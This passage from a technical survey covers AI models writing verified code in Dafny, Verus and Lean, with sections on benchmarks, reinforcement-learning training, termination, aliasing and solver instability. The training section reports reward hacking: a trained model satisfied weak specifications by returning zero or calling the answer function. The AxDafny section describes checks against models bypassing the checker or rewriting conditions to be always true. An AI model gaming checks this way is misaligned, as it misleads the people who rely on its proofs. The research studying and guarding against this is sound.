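Verus programs also take more work to write and verify. They use Rust's fixed-size integers, so the proof has to rule out overflow, and they must follow Rust's rules about which code may modify memory. A Dafny program can use unbounded integers and leave memory management to the language. Some of Dafny's advantage therefore comes from the lighter workload, and someone who needs fast, low-level code would eventually have to do the extra work.

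The third possible explanation is training data, which is scarce for all these languages. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) found about 400 million Python files on GitHub but only 120,000 Dafny files. Models still do best in Dafny, so the amount of data can't fully explain the differences between languages. It probably matters more for Verus, which is newer and easily confused with ordinary Rust. Gemini-3 Flash fixed most of its syntax and type errors in Dafny within a few rounds, but was still making them in Verus after 15. For Lean, Bursuc and colleagues suspect that the problem is the kind of data, because models have mostly learned to use it to prove mathematical theorems, not to verify programs.

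The aligned specifications may also put Lean at a disadvantage. To keep the meaning identical across languages, Zhao and colleagues avoided recursive definitions in some specifications, although such definitions often suit Lean's style of proof. They acknowledge that the resulting Lean can be unnatural. Properly separating these effects would require training the same model on equal amounts of each language and then testing it on equally natural tasks.

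### When the model must write everything

In vericoding and AlgoVeri, the model starts from a finished specification. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether models can write the specification. Its 1,006 problems come from the programming sites LeetCode and Codeforces, and each has an English description, a Verus specification, a working Rust program and a proof.

The researchers wrote the first 91 problems by hand, and a coding agent then drafted the others under human review. The researchers dropped any problem that the agent and a human expert couldn't verify in about 40 minutes, so the benchmark contains only problems that people already know how to verify. They also left out problems that needed floating-point numbers or complex data structures.

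Ten models got one attempt at each task. GPT-5.5 did best overall:

| What the model writes | What it starts from | GPT-5.5's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code | English description | 97.5% |
| Specification | English description | 57.2% |
| Proof | Correct specification and code | 13.8% |
| All three | English description | 6.8% |

The last figure is low because a model has to succeed at all three parts of the same problem. If success on each part were independent, the combined rate would be 0.975 × 0.572 × 0.138, or 7.7%, close to the actual result. The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.7 gives 3.3%, and its actual rate was 3.6%. So combining the parts added no extra difficulty. The models failed at most of the proofs and at about half or more of the specifications.

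A single attempt is also a harsh test of proof writing. Proofs in VeriContest have a median of 94 lines and 12 loop invariants, and Verus rejects the whole program if one necessary invariant is missing or too weak. Hardly any human expert would write such a proof without running the checker along the way.

When Xie and colleagues returned the error messages to GPT-5.5 on a sample of 200 problems, its proof rate rose from 14.5% after one round of repair to 48.5% after ten. Ten separate attempts without error messages reached only 20.5%.

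Models can also write worse code from a formal specification than from an English description. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5% of the English descriptions but only 77.4% of the formal specifications. A common mistake across models was to copy Verus' mathematical integers, which exist only in specifications and proofs, into executable code. Adding the English description to the specification raised GPT-5.5's rate to 84.5%. This fits the training-data explanation, since models have seen many programming problems in English and very few in Verus. Bursuc and colleagues, however, found no significant benefit from adding English descriptions to the VERINA tasks.

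### The proof bottleneck five months later

In May 2026, Xie and colleagues called proof generation the major bottleneck, but by October that bottleneck had largely gone. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, used a tool that translates Rust programs and their specifications into Lean. Three agents running Claude Opus 5.5 then took about 35 hours to prove all 1,325 theorems that came from VeriContest's 1,007 problems (a slightly earlier version had 1,008). The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

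The researchers also ran the original task, with proofs in Verus, on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. Opus 5.5 proved 18 on the first try and 49 within ten attempts.

The models had improved since May, and they also had more chances to use the checker. Those extra chances made a large difference in the Verus run, where the same model went from 36% to 98% by reading error messages. But feedback is of little use to a model that can't act on it. In a smaller test with ten Lean theorems, the older Claude Haiku 4.5 failed all 43 of its attempts, while Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at every setting except the lowest reasoning effort. Both had the same instructions and could submit up to ten times.

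Asymptotic, which makes the translation tool, ran these tests. Any bias toward its own product could hardly have produced false proofs, because Lean's kernel checked every one. Memorization is a more serious concern for the Verus run, because the reference proofs had been public since May and Opus 5.5 may have seen them in training. No Lean proofs of these theorems existed, but a model could have remembered a useful invariant from the Verus version.

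These results also weaken the case for a fixed ranking of languages. Models did much better in Verus than in Lean on the vericoding benchmark, but Opus 5.5 proved nearly everything it tried in both. The Lean agents had more tools, so the comparison doesn't show which language is easier. The large gaps in vericoding and AlgoVeri were probably due more to the models of that period than to any lasting limit of Lean or Verus.

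Neither run required the model to write a specification. By the earlier calculation, a model with GPT-5.5's success rates for code and specifications would complete only about 56% of VeriContest's problems from an English description, even if it never failed at a proof. Most of its failures would come from specifications.

### Smaller benchmarks and slow programs

Several smaller benchmarks test the same abilities. CLEVER has 161 Lean tasks based on HumanEval, a well-known set of Python exercises, and like VERINA it tests specifications, code and proofs. Even with the specifications supplied, the best of the nine 2025 models that Bursuc and colleagues tested solved only 3.7% of CLEVER's tasks. In VeriBench, models must turn Python files into verified Lean versions.

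Breen and colleagues built a Dafny benchmark from 250 competition problems, in which the model gets an English description and a specification and must write the code and proof. Their system, AxDafny, runs a repair loop of up to 20 attempts:

1. A model writes a complete Dafny file.
2. Simple checks reject the file if the specification has changed or if it contains statements that bypass the checker.
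3. Dafny checks the proof, and any errors go back to the model.
4. A second model looks for subtler cheating, such as a condition rewritten so that it is always true.
5. After a failure, a model updates a page of notes on what the earlier attempts have taught it.

The loop solved 56.4% of the problems, compared with 11.6% for a single attempt by GPT-5.5. The loop solved 75% of the easy problems and 28% of the hard ones.

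Breen and colleagues then compiled the verified programs to Python and ran the competition's own tests. Of the 75 verified programs for easy problems, 32 passed, 43 ran out of time or memory, and none gave a wrong answer. The specifications didn't limit running time, so the agent could choose a slow method that was easy to prove correct, and Dafny's Python output added further delays. *P³* notes a similar problem with VERINA and AlgoVeri, where a model can sometimes satisfy the specification with an exponential-time algorithm.

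### Training a model with a checker

A checker can also help to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. The checker scores verified code automatically, as often as the developers' computing budget allows, whereas a person or another model has to judge the quality of an essay.

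Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a master's thesis at MIT, tried this in Dafny. The training method has the model write a group of K programs for the same task and compares their rewards. If program i gets reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose two out of eight programs pass the checker, and a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing program has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, they all have the same reward and the model learns nothing.

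When a model solves a task with probability p, the chance that K attempts give a useful mixture of passes and failures is 1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K. For K = 8, this is 99% if the model solves the task half the time, but only 8% if it solves it one time in a hundred. So the model learns mostly from tasks it already solves sometimes, and a language with few tasks may not have many of these.

Tan's first experiment trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 618 Dafny tasks. The reward was 1 for a program that verified and 0.1 for one that compiled but didn't verify. The average reward on 265 other tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. The run called the checker about 200,000 times.

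Much of this progress came from exploiting flaws in the specifications rather than solving the tasks. One task, about packing cowbells, had a specification that required only a non-negative result, so the model returned zero. Another specification contained a function that computed the answer, and the model called it. Both programs met their specifications, so the checker correctly accepted them and training reinforced the shortcuts.

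Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 grade all 2,334 Dafny tasks that had passed the vericoding benchmark's own filters. It judged that only 1,149 had a faithful enough specification, didn't give away too much of the solution and weren't trivial. Training on these was much harder, and the average reward on unseen tasks peaked at 0.247 and then fell to 0.097.

A third experiment used a repair loop during training. The model had up to four attempts at each task and received the checker's errors after each failure. The reward was 1 for success on the first attempt, 0.75 on the second, and so on down to 0.42 on the fourth. The share of unseen tasks that the model solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%.

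The rise from 5.4% is a better estimate of the training's effect than the gain from 9.7% to 31.1% reported in the thesis's abstract. The 9.7% comes from the previous experiment, which used a much smaller model, a single attempt and a different measure.

It did little to improve repair. Of 90 successes that Tan logged on unseen tasks, 87 came on the first attempt. In the training logs, when the first attempt failed, the model went on to submit an empty or nearly empty program about half the time. Zhao and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem in GPT-OSS-120B, which stopped improving after about three rounds of repair. For that model, using the same computing budget on fresh attempts worked at least as well. But Gemini-3 Flash nearly tripled its success rate in Dafny over 15 rounds. Repair loops seem to beat fresh attempts only when the model is fairly strong.

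### Getting around the shortage of data

Because people have written so little verified code, researchers create their own tasks. Bursuc and colleagues had models translate specifications between languages. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* describes a pipeline that translates solutions to competition problems from Rust into Lean and has produced 2,045 programs and 11,533 candidate specifications. Xie and colleagues had an agent imitate their 91 handwritten examples, and they offer the resulting benchmark as training data.

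Tan suggests several further sources of training data, including proofs by stronger models and pairs of failed and repaired programs, which could teach a model to fix its mistakes. Tan also suggests matching tasks to the model's current ability, so that more groups of attempts contain both passes and failures. Someone has to filter out weak specifications from any source, or more data will just add more of them.

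Another option is to give an unmodified model reference material while it works. Serbanuta and colleagues gave their agents worked examples in the instructions and let them consult proofs that the checker had already accepted. This may be more practical for users of commercial models, who can't retrain them on a new language.

### Why agents can prove large programs but fail small benchmarks

A 40% success rate on textbook algorithms is hard to reconcile with reports of much larger proofs, such as the 7,800-line compiler proof that one agent wrote in four days. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering, 2026) sharpens the contrast by reporting that Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, with human supervision, verified 37 complex algorithms in more than 74,000 lines of Dafny. The largest, which tests whether a graph stays connected when any two of its vertices are removed,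 took 9,731 lines, 370 lemmas and 14 days. The researchers know of no earlier machine-checked proof of this algorithm.

Some of the algorithms that Wesselink and colleagues verified are also in AlgoVeri. Bellman–Ford, which finds shortest paths, and Edmonds–Karp, which finds the maximum flow through a network, are in the graph category, where the models tested on AlgoVeri struggled. Wesselink and colleagues had a verified Bellman–Ford within a day, in 570 lines. Edmonds–Karp took 853 lines and 30 calendar days, which may include long stretches when nobody was working on it.

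The difference is partly due to newer models and partly to a change in how they work. In AlgoVeri, a model submits an answer, reads the errors and tries again, at most 15 times. Wesselink and colleagues' agent can work for days. It first turns a published algorithm into a specification, which a person reviews and locks. It then writes a Python version of the program and runs it on random inputs to test its proposed loop invariants before trying to prove them.

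These tests check for two kinds of fault. An invariant may be false at some point in a run, or it may be true in every real run but too weak for the proof, because it also allows other states from which the next pass through the loop would break it. To find invariants that are too weak, the tool slightly alters a real state, keeps the altered state if the invariant still allows it, and runs the loop body once. In seven cases where every attempt to help the solver had failed, the tests showed that the statement was false.

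The agent next divides the proof into lemmas and works on them separately, with tools that show which ones use up the solver's time. For one graph algorithm, 36 solver timeouts disappeared after the agent hid definitions that the solver didn't need. The agent also keeps notes and reusable lemmas for later projects. If it gets stuck, the human supervisor can suggest a different strategy.

But extra time and structure don't always help. In another part of the thesis, Tan built a system that splits Lean proofs into smaller goals, using GPT-5.3 Codex. On 26 small tasks, it raised the number of successes from 12 to 18. On 30 tasks from a real cryptography library, it solved only two, while the same model without the splitting solved five. The system often used up its budget on subgoals that didn't help complete the proof. A long run is useful only if the agent, or the person supervising it, can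 recognise a bad plan and drop it.

The large projects also don't provide a success rate, because people choose which algorithms to verify, step in when the agent is stuck, and can postpone a proof until they have a better technique. A list of finished proofs may therefore overestimate how well an agent will do on the next program. Benchmarks count every failure under a fixed budget, so they may underestimate what a determined team can do. Serbanuta and colleagues don't yet know how well the complete success on VeriContest will carry over to their customers' code, for which someone has to write the specifications from scratch.

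## What is hard to express in a verifiable language?

VeriContest left out floating-point numbers and complex data structures, and most other benchmark tasks are also short, sequential programs. Larger software runs into three limits. A verifiable language may reject a program that works, it may accept the program but make its properties hard to prove, or its logic may have no direct way to state the property that matters.

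### Programs that may never end

A logic can't allow endless recursion, though ordinary programming languages do. If a logic accepted the definition f(n) = f(n) + 1, subtracting f(n) from both sides would give 0 = 1, and anything follows from a false statement, including that a broken program is correct. The same definition causes no contradiction in Python, because f(n) never returns a number to subtract. The functions that a logic reasons about must therefore be total, meaning that they return a result for every allowed input.

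In Lean, a proof is a value whose type is the statement it proves, so a function that never returns could pass for a proof. The Lean blog post *Recursive definitions in Lean* illustrates this with the function `search`, which tries 0, 1, 2 and so on until a given test produces a value. If the test never does, `search` runs forever, but its type still lets a caller treat the result as a value of any type, including a proof of 1 = 0.

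Dafny and Lean prevent this by requiring every loop or recursive function to have a decreasing measure, like the shrinking n - i in `Largest`. Dafny guesses simple measures, and the programmer supplies harder ones in a `decreases` clause. Dafny's tutorial has a loop that counts up from 0 in steps of 5 until it passes 11, so the measure 11 - i takes the values 11, 6, 1 and -4. Dafny accepts the negative value because the loop has stopped by then.

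Lean automatically accepts a function that calls itself only on a smaller part of its input, such as the rest of a list. But whether Lean recognizes the input as smaller depends on how the code is written. Lean's reference manual shows a countdown function that Lean accepts if it splits n into n' + 1, but rejects if it tests `n == 0` and subtracts one, even though both versions compute the same thing. Lean also accepts an equivalent version that tests with `=` instead of `==`, because it can find a termination proof for that one by itself.

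No algorithm can decide for every program whether it ends, so these languages reject some programs that do end until someone finds a measure that proves they end. Finding one can be very hard. For example, a loop might halve even numbers, and triple odd numbers and add one, until it reaches 1. Proving that this loop ends for every positive whole starting number means proving the Collatz conjecture.

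In Dafny, programmers can skip the termination proof for a loop or method by writing `decreases *`. The method's postconditions are then guaranteed only if it returns, so a method that loops forever satisfies any specification. Dafny's *Specifications* explains that functions and lemmas can't use this option, and that any method that calls a possibly endless method must declare that it might not end either.

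Lean has several ways to define a function without proving that it terminates. A `partial` function runs normally, but the kernel has no access to its definition, so programmers can prove almost nothing about its results beyond their type. That type must have at least one value, so a `partial` function can't serve as a proof of 1 = 0. An `unsafe` function has no such restriction, but every definition that uses it must also be marked `unsafe`. The `partial_fixpoint` option suits functions that may return "no result". It keeps the function's defining equation, so programmers can still prove what the function returns if it terminates.

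Some programs, such as web servers, are supposed to run forever. Turner (1995), in *Elementary Strong Functional Programming*, proposed separating data, which is finite, from codata, which may be infinite. A server can then be written as an endless stream of responses, each of which must arrive after a finite number of steps.

Another workaround is fuel, an extra number that drops by one at each step and stops the program at zero. When an AI verified a compression library in Lean, the main theorem originally covered only data smaller than 2^30 bytes, about a gigabyte. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* traces this limit to the AI's use of fuel. A later version, shown in slides from Lean's developers, lets the caller choose the limit.

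### Can a total language run itself?

There is a classic argument that a language with only total functions can't contain its own interpreter:

1. Give a number to every program in the language that turns one natural number into another.
2. Suppose that the language has an interpreter u, so that u(p, x) is the output of program p on input x.
3. Define d(x) = u(x, x) + 1. This is also a program in the language, so it has some number k.
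4. Then d(k) = u(k, k) + 1. But u(k, k) is the output of program k on input k, which is d(k). So d(k) = d(k) + 1, which is impossible.

In Python, d(k) would simply run forever, so there would be no contradiction.

This rules out less than it seems to. A total language can have an interpreter for itself that takes fuel (a limit on how long it can run) and sometimes returns "out of fuel". Programmers can also opt out of totality for the interpreter and keep the rest of their code total. Lean's developers wrote the Lean compiler in Lean.

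The argument also assumes that any program can take any program's number as input. In *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier*, Brown and Palsberg built a self-interpreter for F-omega, a typed language in which every program ends. F-omega's type rules exclude the step that applies a program to itself. A 2016 post on Andrej Bauer's blog, Mathematics and Computation, notes that whether such a language can have a self-interpreter depends on what counts as an interpreter.

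For every total language, some programs always terminate but the language's own logic can't prove it, and better AI can't change that. Programs that sort a list or process a payment are far from this limit. Having to find a measure to prove termination is a much more common nuisance.

### Two references to one object

Data that several parts of a program can change cause more everyday trouble. Here is a Dafny method that stores two numbers:

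```dafny
class Cell { var value: int }

method SetBoth(x: Cell, y: Cell)
  modifies x, y
  ensures x.value == 1 && y.value == 2
{
  x.value := 1;
  y.value := 2;
}
```

Hoare's assignment rule seems to prove the postcondition. Working backwards, we replace `y.value` with 2, which leaves `x.value == 1`, and then replace `x.value` with 1, which leaves `1 == 1`. But if a caller passes the same cell twice, the second assignment changes `x.value` to 2. The proof is valid only if changing `y.value` leaves `x.value` alone.

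Aliasing occurs when two names refer to the same object. Dafny accounts for this possibility, so it rejects a method that relies on `x` and `y` being different objects until the programmer adds `requires x != y`. One such condition is easy to add, but 100 names form 4,950 pairs, and the two names in any pair might refer to the same object.

Dafny's main remedy is the `modifies` clause, which lists the objects that a method may change. Dafny checks the body against the list, and callers can assume that everything else stays the same. A linked list has too many nodes to list individually, so programmers usually keep a set of its nodes in a ghost variable, which exists only for the proof. The contract can then allow the method to change only the nodes in that set, and can require that two lists share no nodes. The programmer has to keep the set up to date, and the solver has to reason about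 it.

Verus relies on Rust's ownership rules instead. At any moment, a Rust value can have either one mutable reference, which can change it, or any number of read-only references. The compiler rejects a call that passes the same cell as two mutable references, so Verus can treat `x` and `y` as separate variables and Hoare's simple rule works again. But some structures don't fit these rules, such as doubly linked lists, whose neighbouring nodes point to each other. Verus programmers can build them from raw pointers and ghost permissions. Each permission represents the right to use one piece of memory, and the type checker prevents the permission from being copied.

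Separation logic builds the same idea into its formulas. The formula P ∗ Q means that P and Q hold for parts of memory that don't overlap, so "`x` contains 1 ∗ `y` contains 2" implies that `x` and `y` are different cells. Its most useful rule, the frame rule, is that if {P} C {Q} holds, then so does {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}, provided that C doesn't assign to any variable in R. A programmer can therefore verify a list function by considering only the list, then use it in a program with any amount of other data. Fedorin names Iris, a framework for Rocq, as one project that uses separation logic. The logic can handle patterns of sharing that Rust's compiler rejects, though often with more manual proof.

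Ordinary data in Lean never change after creation, so aliasing can't cause this mistake.

### Expressive logic and automation

The more a logic can express, the less of it a computer can settle automatically. Some restricted fragments are decidable, meaning an algorithm always reaches the right answer, given enough time. For example, linear integer arithmetic is decidable. It allows addition and comparison but not multiplying two variables. When a logic has both "for all" statements and multiplication of integer variables, no algorithm can settle every formula, so solvers rely on rules of thumb.

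*Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a Verus function much like `Largest` to show how a solver picks which cases of a "for all" statement to try. The loop invariant is that `ub` is at least as large as each of the first i elements of `a`, and the solver must prove that this still holds after one more pass.

1. The solver assumes the opposite: for some index j₀ below i + 1, `a[j₀]` is greater than the new bound.
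2. It can't try the invariant on every integer, so it uses a trigger, a pattern that suggests which cases to try. Here the trigger is `a[j]`. The expression `a[j₀]` matches it, so the solver applies the invariant to j₀.
3. If j₀ is below i, the invariant gives `a[j₀] <= ub`, and the new bound is at least `ub`. Otherwise j₀ equals i, and the new bound is at least `a[i]`. Both cases contradict the assumption.

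The full query is about 6,000 lines long because Verus adds general facts about vectors and other standard types. If the triggers match too rarely, the solver stops without a proof. If each match creates new expressions that cause further matches, the solver can run out of time. Verus lets programmers choose which lemmas the solver may use automatically. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) explains that marking a lemma `broadcast` turns it into a "for all" statement, which the solver can use wherever the programmer writes `broadcast use`.

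### Proofs that break after small edits

Because solvers rely on rules of thumb, a harmless edit can break a proof. Researchers call this instability or brittleness. In *Introducing DARUM DAfny Resource Usage Measurement* (2025), a Dafny user describes wondering whether a proof had failed because of a changed code comment.

In *Mariposa*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023) measured instability in 17,043 solver queries from six finished projects. They made 60 variants of each query by reordering its statements, 60 by renaming its symbols, and 60 by changing the solver's random seed. None of these changes affects the query's meaning. Roughly, a query counted as unstable if the solver Z3 proved between 5% and 95% of the variants within a minute.

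*Instability Track for SMT-COMP* (Shah, Zhou and colleagues) cites an instability rate of 1% for Verus. The highest rates come from *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (Evans, Hansen and Shorter, 2026), which tested other kinds of queries and used a somewhat different definition.

| Queries | Unstable | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All six projects | 2.6% | Zhou and colleagues |
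| Komodo, the least stable of the six, in Dafny | 5.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Verus projects | 1% | Shah and colleagues |
| Hard model-checking queries, with Z3 | 29% | Evans and colleagues |

Even 2.6% is a nuisance, because a project passes only if every query succeeds. VeriBetrKV, a verified key-value store, had 155 unstable queries out of 5,325. The rate during development is probably higher, since developers fix the worst cases before they finish. The 29% doesn't apply directly to Dafny or Verus. But Evans and colleagues also found that harder queries tend to be less stable, which could matter as AI agents attempt harder proofs.

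Keeping to a decidable fragment seems to make queries more stable. Komodo, a piece of security software, has one version that uses Dafny and another that uses Serval, a tool that requires a fixed limit on every loop and recursion. For the features they share, 4.27% of the Dafny queries were unstable, compared with 0.52% of the Serval queries, though other differences between the versions may explain part of this gap. Ownership-style types helped less. A version of VeriBetrKV that used them had faster queries than the version with Dafny's usual treatment of memory, but the queries were only slightly more stable.

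Careful engineering can also reduce instability. vWasm, a verified compiler in F*, had almost no unstable queries after its developers switched off the solver for nonlinear arithmetic, used few "for all" statements and chose triggers by hand. Few projects can put in that much manual work, though AI agents might reduce the effort required.

Some of the instability comes from the solvers themselves. Between two versions of Z3, 285 queries went from stable to unstable, and Zhou and colleagues traced two-thirds of them to two small changes in how Z3 sorts the parts of "or" statements. In *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability* (2025), Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues investigated 11 unstable queries by hand. Six were unstable because of bugs in Z3, two because of bad settings, and three because of triggers that didn't work as their users expected. Once the bugs were fixed, three queries that had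 always timed out after a minute took less than a second.

Cebeci and colleagues conjecture that most instability has fixable causes like these, but their eleven queries, which they didn't choose systematically, are thin evidence for that claim. In *Cazamariposas*, Zhou, Shah and colleagues also treat instability case by case, using a tool that diagnoses an unstable query and then removes unnecessary uses of "for all" statements or adds missing ones. However, *Instability Track for SMT-COMP* reports that instability remains common even with fixes like these.

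### De Moura's case against solvers

De Moura created Z3 before Lean, which he started in 2013 partly because Z3 proofs were brittle. He argues that a solver returns only pass or fail, that an AI can't steer it, and that rewording a specification without changing its meaning can break a proof. He wants the AI to control the search and see after each step what it has assumed and what remains to be proved.

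Most models tested on both languages nevertheless did much better in Dafny than in Lean. Having the solver fill in small steps helped them more than not seeing its steps hurt them. But those benchmarks measured only whether a model could find a proof once, not whether the proof would still check after a year of edits and solver upgrades, which is the other half of de Moura's complaint.

Proofs can be brittle. In Lean, for example, they break when lemmas or tactics change. An AI that can write a proof can often repair it too, so brittleness may be less of a problem than it was when people made the repairs.

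The two approaches are also becoming more alike. Lean's `grind` tactic uses triggers and other solver techniques, but produces a proof that the kernel can check. Velvet is a Dafny-style verifier inside Lean. In preliminary results from Lean's developers, it went from about three times slower than Dafny to faster on 24 of 27 benchmarks. Sundance, in turn, is a small solver that produces a checkable proof whenever it reports success. It solved 73.7% of a large set of Dafny queries, so it can't yet replace Z3, but it shows that users of a solver-based language needn't have to trust the solver.

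### Four versions of the same program

If a proof fails, an AI can also rewrite the program. Yu and Martins (2026), in *Diversifying to Verify*, tested how much this matters on 73 programming tasks in Why3, another solver-based verification system. For each task, GPT models wrote specifications for arrays and for lists, then wrote a recursive program and a program with loops for each data structure. All 292 programs passed their tests. A model then added invariants and other annotations, and had two chances to repair a failed proof.

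| Version | Verified at first | Verified after repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Array, recursive | 28 of 73 | 44 of 73 |
| Array, loops | 21 of 73 | 35 of 73 |
| List, recursive | 30 of 73 | 40 of 73 |
| List, loops | 17 of 73 | 35 of 73 |

Recursion made more difference than the choice between arrays and lists. Many of the specifications were recursive, so a recursive program could follow the same structure. When the models wrote loops instead, their invariants often left out part of what the program had done so far. One proof about alternating sequences failed because it lacked the fact that an alternating sequence still alternates after its last element is removed. The same code passed when the researchers added lemmas for this by hand.

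At least one version passed for 49 tasks, compared with 44 for recursive array programs alone. This is a small gain for four times as many programs, and more repairs to one version might have done as well for the same effort. Repairs also narrowed the gap between recursion and loops from 20 programs to 14, so loops may be a smaller handicap for a stronger model or one with more attempts.

### A language without loops

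Bosque, which Mark Marron introduced at Microsoft Research in 2019, leaves out features that make code hard for people to understand, because Marron argues that they also make it hard for solvers. He later extended the argument to AI models.

Bosque has no loops. Programs instead use operations on whole collections, such as keeping the elements that pass a test or applying a function to each one. The language's tools can have a fixed logical description of each operation, so the programmer doesn't need to write an invariant. Programmers can use recursion but must mark it. Data never change after creation, and programs can't check whether two equal values are the same object in memory, so aliasing has no effect. Bosque also avoids leaving details such as evaluation order to the compiler, so the same input always gives the same result.

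These restrictions make some algorithms awkward to write, such as graph searches, which usually update a table of visited nodes, and fast sorting methods that move elements in place. Yu and Martins found that programs without loops were easier to verify, which gives Bosque modest support, but their recursive programs were written in an ordinary verification language, not Bosque. Models have also seen very little Bosque code.

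### Threads and the outside world

A precondition and a postcondition describe the program's state before and after a piece of code runs. With several threads, the steps in between also matter. If two threads each add one to a counter that starts at 0, both may read 0 before either writes, which leaves the counter at 1 instead of 2. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. Dafny's reference manual describes the language as sequential, so ordinary Dafny contracts assume that no other thread interferes.

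Verus and Iris support direct reasoning about threads. A common method is to attach an invariant to each lock. The proof may assume the invariant when a thread takes the lock, and must show that the thread restores it before releasing the lock. The proof then covers every interleaving without listing each one.

Some properties, such as "every request eventually gets a reply", concern runs that never end. Temporal logic, used in tools such as TLA+, has operators for "always" and "eventually". Dafny has no such operators, but programmers can define a system's possible histories as ordinary data and prove things about them. IronFleet did this to verify distributed systems. Rabia is a protocol that lets several computers agree on a value, and Veil, a tool in Lean, has verified it for any number of computers. According to de Moura, the work exposed an inconsistency in an earlier verification of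 Rabia. A proof about a protocol doesn't cover the code that implements it unless someone also proves that the code matches the protocol.

Input and output need a similar model. The Lean slides, for example, include a tiny language with an `input` command. The command's rule adds each input to a list of events and requires the postcondition to hold for every possible input value. This lets a specification relate what a program reads to what it does, but the operating system still has to behave as the model describes.

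A library written in another language adds to the trusted base, because the checker has to accept the library's contract without proof. A Google team that uses Lean to verify low-level Rust code writes such contracts for operations that Lean can't inspect, and labels each one as an axiom.

### Floating point, timing and memory

Dafny's `real` type represents exact real numbers, but most numerical software uses floating-point numbers, which round after each operation. In standard double precision, (10^17 − 10^17) + 1 is 1, but 10^17 + (−10^17 + 1) is 0. A proof that rearranges a sum is therefore valid for real numbers but not for the program. Proof assistants can model the rounding exactly, but then even simple algebra needs a bound on the error.

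The mismatch between real numbers and floating-point numbers has caused security problems. Differential privacy adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal little about any one person. The usual proofs assume noise drawn from the real numbers, but Ilya Mironov showed that when a program uses floating-point numbers, an attacker can use the gaps between them to recover private information. SampCert, a Lean project that Amazon uses in a data-sharing service, draws its noise from whole numbers instead, and its proofs take more than 12,000 lines.

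Timing is harder to specify because an ordinary contract concerns one run at a time. To state that an encryption function doesn't leak its key through timing, we must compare two runs with the same public input and different keys. A common method is to record every branch the program takes and every memory address it uses, then prove that the two records are identical. This catches a branch that depends on the key, but not a processor instruction that takes longer for some numbers, unless the records account for that too. De Moura concedes that such proofs need specialised sublanguages.

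Programmers can also limit how many steps a program takes by adding a ghost counter that goes up at each step and a postcondition such as "at most 3n steps". This would have ruled out many of the slow programs that passed AxDafny's checks. The running time in seconds still depends on the compiler and the processor.

Memory use is also hard to express. A ghost counter can track how much memory a program requests, but Dafny and Lean normally assume that memory never runs out. Their unbounded integers can grow until they use up the available memory, and a deep recursion that provably ends can still overflow the stack. How much stack each call uses depends on the compiled code, which a proof about the source doesn't cover.

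## Does verified code run slower?

A correctness proof can't slow a program down, because the compiler discards it before the program runs. Verified programs are still often slower than good C or Rust, mainly because programmers keep the proofs short by using unbounded integers and immutable data. They can write faster code in verifiable languages, but that code usually requires more proof.

### What the compiler discards

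The Lean function `largest` takes an argument `h`, a proof that the array isn't empty. The result doesn't depend on `h`, so Lean's compiler erases `h`. Dafny and Verus also erase contracts, loop invariants and ghost variables. Rocq users call this step extraction, and *Compiling Lean programs with Rocq's extraction pipeline* (Dima, 2025) applies Rocq's version to Lean programs.

A program runs slower if it has to justify each step as it runs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes an attempt to build a checker for Lean proofs that worked this way. Whenever it simplified an expression, it also had to prove that the old and new expressions had the same meaning. It could handle a good part of Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, but producing these extra proofs made it too slow for practical use. Breitner's later checker, con-leche, doesn't have to justify its steps during a run because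 a single proof covers every run.

A proof can even make a program faster. Rust normally checks at run time that an array index is in range, unless the compiler can work this out. Lean can skip the check if the programmer has proved that the index is in range. Lean can also omit a branch if the programmer has proved that the program never reaches it. In the forum thread *Mysterious quote suggests that Lean is faster than Rust* (Butterley, 2025), Markus Himmel, who wrote Lean's tree-based map, reported testing this. He replaced instructions to crash in supposedly impossible cases with proofs that those cases can't happen, and the code that rebalances the tree became a few percent faster. The benchmark covered one small operation, so a whole program would probably gain less.

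Rust programmers can also tell the compiler to assume that a branch is unreachable. If they are wrong, the program's behaviour is undefined, so they would want a proof there too.

### The price of unbounded integers

Suppose a program sums an array of whole numbers in a running total s. With unbounded integers, the proof needs little more than the invariant that s is the sum of the first i elements. Each pass adds `a[i]` to s, so the invariant still holds for i + 1.

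Adding two integers may take more than one machine instruction. Lean stores small integers in a single machine word and large ones as separate objects in memory, so it has to check which kind it has and whether the result still fits in one word. When Dafny compiles to Java or C#, its `int` becomes a big-integer object, and the program may create a new one for each addition.

A 64-bit total avoids all this but can overflow. If the array contains 2^63 twice, the true sum is 2^64, which wraps around to 0. So the fast version has an extra proof obligation:

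```
No overflow    invariant and i < n    implies    s + a[i] < 2^64
```

The old invariant isn't enough to prove this, because it puts no limit on the sum. Suppose, then, that the elements are unsigned 32-bit numbers, so that each is at most M = 2^32 − 1, and add a precondition that n is at most 2^32. The loop also gets a second invariant, s ≤ i × M. It holds at the start, where both sides are 0. On each pass,

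s + a[i] ≤ i × M + M = (i + 1) × M ≤ 2^32 × M = 2^64 − 2^32

This keeps the new invariant true and also rules out overflow.

Callers now have to prove that their arrays have at most 2^32 elements, which is easy because a longer array would exceed 16 gibibytes. If the elements were 64-bit numbers, callers would have to limit the values instead, and might have to trace them back to where the program first read them. Adam Langley raises a related worry on his blog, ImperialViolet, that very precise types can turn a small change into a large one, because the change spreads to everything that depends on those types.

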